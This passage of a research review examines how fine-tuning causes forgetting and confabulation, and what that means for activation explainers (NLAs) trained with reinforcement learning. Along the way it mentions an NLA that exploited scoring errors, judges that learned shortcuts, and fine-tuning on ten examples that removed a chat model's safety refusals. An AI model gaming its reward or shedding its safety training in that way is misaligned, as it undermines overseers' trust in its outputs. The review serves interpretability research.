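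To test the idea, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the label for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. A curve fitted to $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In language models, $D$ explained 71%.

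The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, and $D$ predicted forgetting across them. This suggests that a high learning rate is risky mainly because it moves a model's outputs further from what they were before fine-tuning, though the study did not isolate the learning rate's effect.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at this measure while comparing two ways of teaching a model the same task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with either supervised examples or reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar levels of new skill only with a drop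 in the benchmark scores, which was largest when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in two ways that might affect forgetting: the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from its mistakes. To separate these effects, the team tested four training methods on the science questions. Training on only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to supervised data from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from on-policy data, meaning text the model produces itself.

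A short calculation shows why. Suppose the original model $p$ answers a prompt correctly with probability $Z$. Discard its wrong answers, keep the correct ones in their original proportions, and call the result $q^*$. Then for any model $q$ that always answers correctly,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q^*) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the always-correct model nearest to the original. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards moves a model toward the nearest always-correct one. Supervised labels can move it toward any correct answers, including ones the original model would almost never have written. The proof measures distance in the opposite direction from $D$, but in the small network, distance measured that way predicted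 forgetting almost as well as $D$ did.

Supervised training does not have to cause this much forgetting. When the small network was trained on supervised labels chosen to keep $D$ as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Harmon and colleagues, however, found no systematic difference between released reasoning models trained in the two ways. Shenfeld and colleagues held the task and the prompts fixed, while the released models differed in almost everything, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But in practice, the choice of method can evidently matter less than the choice of data.

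The on-policy result is discouraging for activation oracles, because they learn from answers they didn't write. During its warm start, a verbalizer also learns from text it didn't write, but in the reinforcement learning that follows, it learns from its own explanations. If the on-policy result holds for explainers, the warm start should cause more forgetting, relative to how much the model learns, than the reinforcement learning.

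There is reason to doubt that it holds. The calculation above includes a minimum distance of $\log(1/Z)$, so a model that already succeeds half the time has to move by at least 1 bit, and one that succeeds once in a million tries has to move by at least about 20 bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got nonsense from models that had not been fine-tuned, so even the nearest good verbalizer may be far from the original model.

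A large $D$ may, however, be less worrying for an explainer than for other models. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models on ordinary text prompts, where a change in behavior on some prompts can easily affect behavior on similar ones. A prompt with an activation inserted into it is unlike anything the original model has seen, so an explainer could in principle behave completely differently on such prompts and much as before on everything else. The theory doesn't apply to the reconstructor, because it outputs a vector, not a distribution over answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that they tested only moderate-sized models and don't know why a larger $D$ goes with more forgetting.

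### Abilities that were fragile from the start

How a model first learned an ability also affects how easily it forgets that ability. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one series of runs, they trained the smaller model on general web text, then on a collection of music texts, and then on chemistry texts. In some of these runs, they also mixed part of the music collection into the initial web text.

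All the models trained on music until they stopped improving, and they ended up about equally good at it. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen some music in the first stage had forgotten less of it. To check whether extra practice explained this, the researchers also ran a version in which every model saw each music text exactly once. Moving some of those texts into the first stage made the models worse at music right after the music training, but better at it after the chemistry training.

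Their explanation uses a simple linear network and resembles the two-weight example. A model trained on music late learns it mostly by adjusting features it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites them. A model trained on music early can develop features specific to music, which chemistry training doesn't change. Two models with equal scores before fine-tuning can therefore forget very different amounts.

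Developers of explainers usually start from an existing model, so they can't easily use this method. But the result suggests checking whether the model still follows instructions and admits when it doesn't know something. Models typically learn these habits near the end of their training, so the habits may be more fragile than factual knowledge. Losing the habit of admitting ignorance would be especially bad for an explainer. Feng and colleagues didn't directly compare how easily models lose these habits and factual knowledge. Their models were also small, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks.

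### Erased, or only no longer used?

A fine-tuned model can fail a test even if it still has the knowledge it needs. When Harmon and colleagues asked coding models general questions in a chat prompt, the models often added program code that contained the answer, and the scoring software missed it. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included worked examples of the expected format. An explainer trained on a million examples to write short snippets could fail a general test for the same reason.

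According to Harmon and colleagues, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argued more broadly that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces but doesn't erase its capabilities. If so, changing the prompt should be enough to bring an old ability back.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) report this kind of recovery in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They restored performance on earlier tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning, or by adding meaningless text to the instructions. The meaningless text is the better evidence, because partial reasoning might give away some of the answer. The affected models had come to depend less on their instructions when writing out their reasoning, so the instructions no longer triggered abilities that the models still had.

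Zheng and colleagues tested the idea under tighter control by inventing facts that a model could have learned only from their data. They wrote biographies of fictional people, including birthdays, universities and employers, and trained a new language model on 100,000 of these. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

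To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from throughout the training, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining couldn't supply the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts would have failed. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and was still 96% for the copy from the end. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

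*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that recovery is easy because the new training mainly disrupts the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins its answer wrongly will fail even if it could have finished an answer that began correctly.

The biography experiment is good evidence that a collapse in accuracy can be almost entirely reversible. But the model had practiced the old facts over a very long training run, and most facts in web text are repeated far less often. The recovery also required further training on thousands of old questions, which is a weaker result than recovery through a prompt would be.

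Zheng and colleagues' other example, about safety, is less convincing. Training on ten examples reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This may show that the old safety training had survived, or that ten examples are enough to teach a language model to refuse.

Models do seem to lose some knowledge with enough fine-tuning. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on instructions for ten passes through the data. At several points they took a copy, trained it briefly on ordinary web text to undo the change in style without teaching it much new, and tested its knowledge of school and university subjects. Copies from the early passes recovered to the original model's level or slightly above it, while copies from the later passes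 improved but stayed below it. The differences were only a few percentage points, and longer retraining might have closed the gap, so these results don't prove that the knowledge was permanently lost.

If a verbalizer always gets the same prompt, an ability it no longer uses helps it no more than one it has lost. But brief retraining or a different prompt may revive an unused ability, whereas knowledge that training would erase from the weights has to be protected during training or taught again afterwards. It is not yet known whether a LoRA oracle can use the original model's abilities while the LoRA addition is in place. Researchers could adapt the biography test to find out. They would take a set of general questions that the original model could answer, retrain an explainer briefly on half of them, and see whether it can again answer the other half.

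## Does fine-tuning make models invent more in other tasks?

Fine-tuning often makes models invent more. Researchers have measured this in tasks where they can check the answers, such as questions about trivia or photographs. The cause is less clear. The model may have lost an ability and now get wrong what it used to get right, or it may have learned to guess, answering confidently whether or not it has grounds to.

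An explainer might invent the claim that Maria is stranded in Milan because fine-tuning has degraded its knowledge of Italian cities, or because nearly every explanation in its training data named a place. Preserving the model's earlier abilities could prevent the loss of knowledge, but it would not stop the explainer from habitually naming a place. Fixing that requires training examples or rewards that let the explainer leave the place out.

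### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on separate questions it could answer only from its earlier knowledge.

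The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did no harm if training stopped early. They did a lot of harm once the model had memorized them, which took up to 50 passes through the data. After training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on facts it had known firmly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Across all the training sets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

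$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning them lowers the score by about 4 points.

The damage extended to kinds of question not in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers. When they replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy no longer fell with longer training.

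That remedy doesn't show what caused the problem, because replacing the answers removes both the encouragement to guess and the new facts. It would work equally well if the new facts had been damaging the old ones. The model also got fewer questions right overall. At the end of training, it scored about 34% on the whole test, counting declined questions as wrong, compared with 39% for the model that always answered.

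*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and tested the two explanations against each other. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it hadn't known, and stayed stable when the training data contained only facts it already knew. The researchers then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and a million codes lowered it by no more than 4, although a habit of guessing should develop equally in both cases.

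Their explanation is interference between similar entries in the model's memory. Suppose the model learns that a new place $j$ belongs to country $a_j$. For an old place $h$, the score of any country $y$ then changes by roughly

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each $k$ is the model's internal vector for a place, each $u$ is the output direction for a country, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model, and it plays the same part as the overlap $a \cdot b$ in the two-weight example. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan toward Greece as well.

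The codes are not a perfect control, because a model could learn to guess only when a code is present. But the test questions were about facts the model had reliably recalled, and learning to guess about unfamiliar things shouldn't affect those, so interference seems the better explanation for them. This counts as a lost ability, although Kaplan and colleagues note that the facts may still be in the weights but harder to recall.

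Among explainers, the closest parallel is the warm start of an NLA, where the verbalizer has to reproduce details that Claude saw in the text but that the activation may not contain. PaLM, however, lacked the facts in its weights and could eventually memorize them question by question. An explainer lacks the details in its input and has less opportunity to memorize each of its hundreds of thousands of examples. The late collapse that Gekhman and colleagues saw may therefore be uncommon in explainers, although a model can learn to guess without memorizing anything.

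### How a model learns to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) show this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the data arranged so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. On new questions that the model knew about, it favored the right letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C.

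During training, the model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still reduce its error by learning which answers they tend to have. Kang and colleagues write this blind guess as

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In ordinary supervised training, the best blind guess is the mix of answers found among the unfamiliar examples.

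The same reasoning applies to an explainer that can read part of an activation. Let $r(h)$ be everything the explainer can read from activation $h$, and let $y$ be a detail in the summary it must produce. The prediction that minimizes the loss is

$$P^*(y \mid h) = \Pr(y \mid r(h))$$

Suppose $r(h)$ shows that a passage is about a certain dynasty but not which king it mentions, and the training summaries always name one of ten kings, each equally often. The ideal explainer will then name a king every time and be wrong nine times out of ten, even though it has forgotten nothing. This would produce the pattern of right themes and wrong specifics that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in NLA explanations.

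Reinforcement learning can make a model invent more or less, depending on the reward. When Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, the model learned to give that answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $5p - 3$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns under the second reward only if $p$ is above 0.6.

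An NLA's reward appears closer to the version that encourages guessing. Dingeto found that falsifying a specific claim rarely changed the reconstruction much, so leaving out a doubtful detail would have done little to raise the verbalizer's reward in that NLA.

Training on the model's own answers doesn't solve this problem, even though it tends to reduce forgetting. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) report in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

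A model that invents answers may still have internal signals that it lacks the answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multi-step trivia questions. The model then often made up answers to questions with false premises, but linear probes on its activations could still distinguish which questions had an answer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one. The model recovered much of its honesty after only 60 updates on examples that included refusals.

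As with Llama 2's ten refusal examples, the recovery might be new learning, so the probes are stronger evidence, though they may partly detect the odd wording of false-premise questions. Researchers could test an explainer the same way by training a probe on its own activations to separate supported claims from confabulations. If the probe worked, the explainer would have the information it needs to leave out unsupported claims, and the fix would be to train it to use that information.

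### When the input is a new kind of vector

The language model inside an image-reading model, like an explainer, has to put into words vectors that didn't come from text in its prompt. In LLaVA, an early example, a vision network turns a picture into vectors, a small linear layer converts these into the format of word vectors, and the language model reads them alongside the question.

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA on standard sets of labeled pictures and tested it on others. When they trained only the linear layer, one pass through CIFAR-10, a set of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, raised accuracy on miniImagenet, a more varied set, from 14% to 35%. Two more passes lowered it to 31%. When they also trained the language model with LoRA, a single pass through CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on the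 100 categories of CIFAR-100 from 35% to 0.4%.

After LoRA training on handwritten digits, the model described a picture of an airplane as "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5, used as a strict judge, marked such answers wrong. Zhai and colleagues also tried a lenient method, which picks the label closest in meaning to the model's answer. The table compares results from the two methods for the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after three passes through the digits.

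| Test pictures | Strict: before | Strict: after | Lenient: before | Lenient: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 7.0% | 68.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 1.6% | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| miniImagenet | 14.1% | 1.0% | 28.4% | 29.0% |

The model had lost almost none of its ability as measured by the lenient method. It could still recognize the airplane, but it now tended to end its answers with a digit.

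Training on CIFAR-10 did more lasting harm. The lenient score on CIFAR-100 fell to 6%, because the model now answered with one of its ten training labels. It called 95% of French bulldogs "dog", which is true but too general, and 74% of Arctic foxes "dog", which is false. Its choice of label still depended on what the picture looked like, so the model still received the visual information but had stopped using the words it needed to report it.

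Explainers could fail in the same way, but probably less severely, because their training texts cover far more than ten subjects and an activation from a copy of the same model is less foreign to the explainer than a picture. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer match to the warm start. It trained small image-reading models on long, detailed captions, which risked teaching them to invent details they couldn't see. Adapting the captions to what each model could perceive reduced the inventions and kept the descriptions rich. The equivalent for an NLA would be to remove from Claude's summaries any details that the activation doesn't convey.

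Models that read only text can also repeat their training answers in unrelated tasks. *MIXSD* (2026) taught Qwen3-1.7B facts about a fictional world and then gave it a general knowledge exam. Of the model's wrong answers, 50.7% named fictional entities from the training data, 48.0% were short, template-like replies, and only 0.4% were coherent attempts. This fits an earlier result described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), where newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

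Another result from the same study is more worrying for explainers because it concerns reading the input. The original 1.7-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the necessary facts among many distractors. After fine-tuning on a smaller fictional world, it answered 9% correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 98% to 77%, and a 4-billion-parameter model improved. The study didn't briefly retrain the small model to see whether the skill would return, so the model may have lost the ability or may have learned a very strong habit.

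The proposed remedy is to build training answers partly from the model's own wording. This nearly eliminated the leaked names and template replies, and the 8-billion-parameter model kept its average score on general tests. The study lists factual calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as something ordinary fine-tuning damages. But it measured only accuracy and types of error, so it doesn't show that the remedy preserves calibration.

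### Reasoning that no longer affects the answer

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) studied the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. They call this reasoning faithful if it influences the answer. To test this, they cut the reasoning short, replaced the later steps with filler, or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed.

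In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. Fine-tuning barely changed the faithfulness of the GPT models' reasoning. Llama's reasoning generally became less faithful after training on the medical or common-sense questions, and its final answer more often stayed the same when most of the reasoning was missing. The medical and common-sense training examples contained only answers, while the mathematics examples included the steps. This suggests that Llama learned to answer directly, but its reasoning also became less accurate, so it may have lost some skill as well.

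One of their examples is a medical question that mentions a photograph of a patient's eye, which Llama couldn't see because it takes only text. The original model confabulated an ulcer in the photograph. The fine-tuned model didn't, but its text was shallow and repeated, step after step, that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention.

This evidence applies only loosely to explanations of activations. Like Dingeto's test of NLAs, these tests measure how much the text influences a later result, not whether the text is true. GPT-4's reasoning scored as rather unfaithful even before fine-tuning, perhaps because GPT-4 could answer many of the questions without that reasoning.

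Training a model to be more faithful can also make it less accurate. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made a model's reasoning more faithful on a test of common misconceptions, but lowered its accuracy on that test by about 20%.

### Judges that know one format

Developers also fine-tune language models to grade other models' answers. Like explainers, these judges have a fixed prompt and output format. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on each other's tasks. JudgeLM scored 82% on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84%. On the same test, Prometheus, which had been trained to grade one answer at a time, scored 25% when it had to choose between two answers and 54% when it graded them separately.

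The judges also did worse than chance on test sets that paired a correct answer with a more fluent or longer wrong one, choosing correctly 17% to 47% of the time. Telling them to grade only one quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference, and two of them kept to their usual output format when asked to reason first. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions. But they compared the judges with GPT-4, not with the models the judges were fine-tuned from, which may already have been poor at these tasks.

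*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does include the original models for comparison. It trained two judges to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Both scored nearly 100%, while Qwen3-8B had scored about 50% before training. When the agent's log continued past the usual stopping point, with the faulty step unchanged, the judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points because they had learned to rely on a pattern in how the logs ended. A high score on the training format can therefore come from a shortcut, and so can an explainer's high score on held-out examples of its own format.

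A new prompt is sometimes enough to stop such behavior. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama-2 models trained on classification scored almost zero on writing tasks, but one of them wrote summaries again when given a different prompt format.

Specialized training also doesn't always make a model worse at other tasks. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that did about as well on general tests as the standard chat model built from the same base. The paper attributes this to training examples that required detailed, step-by-step analysis. A verbalizer gets much less practice at such analysis because it learns to write short snippets.

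## Do explanations get less accurate as an NLA is trained?

If fine-tuning gradually destroys abilities that an NLA needs, its explanations should get worse as training continues. Researchers can check this by grading explanations from copies of the verbalizer saved at intervals during reinforcement learning. For Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout. Two teams using smaller open models found that the rate rose, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Most of the false claims were already there when reinforcement learning began.

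### A flat rate in Anthropic's runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 during training. Five tests measured whether a reader could recover known facts from the explanations alone, and scores on all five improved as FVE rose. Some gains were small. For example, the Opus NLA's score on questions about properties of the text rose from 83% to 86%.

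The explanations also made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. A closer analysis of the Opus NLA, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, found that the explanations were more reliable about themes than about specifics. The false claims were mostly still related to the passage.

Writing quality, by contrast, declined steadily, but the team found little sign that the explanations relied on a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

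The team had some reason to expect confabulation to fall, since deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Instead, the rate stayed flat. Because it didn't rise, they think it less likely that reinforcement learning directly rewards confabulation. A flat rate also fits poorly with the theory that forgetting causes confabulation. If the verbalizer were steadily losing knowledge it needed, its claims should have become less accurate, unless it was getting better at reading activations at about the same pace.

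### A rising rate in open models

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They tested each NLA every 100 steps, up to step 1,600. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. A claim counted against the explanation if the text contradicted or didn't support it. The judge ignored predictions about what comes next and claims about the target model's hidden reasoning, because it couldn't check either against the text.

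A second judgment, made without the source text, counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences, repetition and statements that conflict with each other. The team combined both problems into a confabulation index:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support after $t$ steps of reinforcement learning, and $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per explanation. The index equals 1 at the end of the warm start. It rose with FVE (correlation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus).

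Those correlations don't show that one quantity causes the other, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly. The claims did get less accurate, but most of the rise in the index seems to come from the verbalizer's worse writing. Late in training, the share of bad claims was up by at most 11 percentage points, from a starting level of at least two-thirds, so $R(t)/R(0)$ can't have been much above 1.15. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, so they roughly doubled or more.

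Meanwhile the explanations became less shallow. The team assembled 658 pairs of similar texts, along the lines of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. The judge then tried to answer from an explanation alone. For each text with correct answer $y$, the score compares the explanation of that text with the explanation of its partner:

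$$S = \log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{own}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{partner}})}$$

An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero. Each text in a pair takes a turn as the target, so the average score can be converted into the typical odds the judge gave the right answer. These odds were between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 after the warm start, depending on the model, and between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1 a few hundred steps later. So the verbalizers were learning to report what distinguishes one activation from another, even as more of their claims failed the check against the text.

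One of the Qwen explanations suggests how both can happen. The source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The names in the explanation, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", are all wrong. But a reader would still learn that the passage gives a person's real name, and two of the invented surnames look a little like Grizzell.

Lek and colleagues also graded the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. They found that 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Those claims made up more than half the words in the explanations. In an evaluation quoted in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, nearly every NLA explanation contained at least one claim that the surrounding context directly contradicted.

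The explanations can still be useful despite these figures. Using explanations from the same four NLAs, the judge could answer 79% to 86% of questions about the source text and pick the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

### Starting from false statements

The July 2026 study that gave an NLA implausible warm-start summaries also tracked accuracy during training. It used Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released code, with an ordinary NLA trained for comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, under instructions to give partial credit generously.

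The score for the ordinary NLA's claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. The NLA that began with false statements reached nearly the same FVE, but its score rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The 7.6% is close to what Lek and colleagues found for Anthropic's released Qwen NLA, where the text supported 7.4% of claims, though both the NLA and the judge were different.

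Reinforcement learning removes some of what the verbalizer learned in the warm start. In another version of the experiment, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to all its explanations, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a remark that fits every activation equally well takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

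The false claims may have survived because they convey a passage's theme even when their details are wrong. Dingeto found that falsifying a specific claim rarely affects reconstruction, but those tests replaced one detail with another of the same kind. If an explanation names the wrong Korean king and a second wrong king is swapped in, the reconstructor can still infer that the passage is about Korean royal history. The tests therefore don't show that false claims are as useless as the remarks about Carthage. The value of conveying the theme would also explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but related claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

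The false summaries also contained some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to write only false statements. The part of an explanation that describes the final token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on that part reached an FVE of 0.67, almost as high as the ordinary NLA's.

A follow-up experiment trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It did this badly, and its FVE after the warm start was only 0.19. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.67 and it wrote invented passages that often resembled the original in subject or tone. This was one quick run, but it adds to the evidence that very different kinds of text, most of them untrue, can get nearly the same reconstruction score.

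### Gains that don't last

Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, with three runs of each of four variants of the recipe, and tracked what an auditor could learn from the explanations over 500 training steps. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 read explanations of activations from a book excerpt and judged whether the book dated from 1700–1780, 1780–1860 or 1860–1920. In another, Qwen answered a mathematics problem without writing out any reasoning, and Claude checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. A third, the "taboo" test, used versions of Qwen that keep a word secret. In the fourth, the researchers added a vector for a concept to the model's activations and checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept.

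Scores on every evaluation rose sharply during the first 100 training steps. After that, scores for mathematics and historical period fell, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. Scores for the secret word and the added concept kept improving for most of training. Scores for guessing a blog author's age and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer barely changed after step 100.

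The declines are averaged over 12 runs, so one unlucky run probably doesn't explain them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information an auditor would want with information more useful for reconstruction.

The best checkpoint for an auditor therefore depends on the question, and isn't necessarily the last one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited scoring errors. Mentions of this motive generally increased during training, but spiked around the midpoint for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

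### Why the results differ

The four sets of runs differ in almost every respect that could affect the error rate.

| Target models | Judge | What counts as an error | Accuracy during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, in the closer analysis | A verifiably false claim about the input | Roughly flat |
| Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary and false starts) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Any shortfall from full truth, with partial credit | Fell from 21% to 7.6% after an ordinary start |
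| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A claim that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Fell by up to 11 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | A claim about the text that the judge grades incorrect | Rose in the first 100 steps |

The last entry relies on Bazzani and Mossing's statement that all their evaluations, which include the accuracy of claims about the text, improved early on. They don't report separately how that accuracy changed later.

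The definition of an error can change whether the measured error rate rises or falls, as well as how high it is. Suppose an explanation of the sentence about Maria makes ten claims. The text supports two, contradicts three and doesn't address five, such as whether she is in Milan. Lek and colleagues' definition counts both the contradicted and the unaddressed claims as bad, which gives 80%. A judge that counts only contradictions would report 30%. A judge that leaves out the claims it can't settle would report 40% accuracy, because the text supports two of the remaining five.

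Now suppose that after more training the explanation contains five more claims, which the text neither supports nor contradicts. The first measure rises to 87%, the second falls to 20%, and the third doesn't change. Real judges are less consistent, since an invented quotation is false and most judges will mark it as false. But when an explanation contains more unsupported claims, its measured accuracy can fall, rise or stay the same depending on how the judge treats them.

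A shift from general to specific claims could have a similar effect. The false-start study put the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA at 64% for themes and 24% for details. If half of an explanation's claims are themes and half are details, 44% will be true. If the share of themes falls to a quarter, 34% will be true, even though the verbalizer is as reliable as before on each kind. Lek and colleagues found that explanations became better at distinguishing similar texts, so some shift toward details seems likely. Grading themes and details separately at each stage of training would show how much of the rise in false claims comes from this shift.

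The target models matter too. Among the released NLAs, the two largest had the lowest share of bad claims, and Anthropic's Claude models are presumably larger than the 7- to 12-billion-parameter models in the other runs. A larger verbalizer might read activations better or forget less, but we can't tell which from the error rates alone. The released NLAs also come from different model families and use activations from different layers, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

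The training data also differed. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to write its warm-start summaries, Lek and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B, and Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's summaries list four or five features of the text, and Bazzani and Mossing's list two or three. Claude NLAs can also write longer explanations, up to about 500 tokens compared with 150 in the open-model runs. A tighter limit might favor names and invented quotations that suggest a theme in a few words, though nobody seems to have tested this.

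A flat rate and a rise of up to 11 points aren't very different. Fraser-Taliente et al. and Lek et al. both found a high level of confabulation, and both found that explanations became more informative but clearly worse written during training.

### Changing the reward

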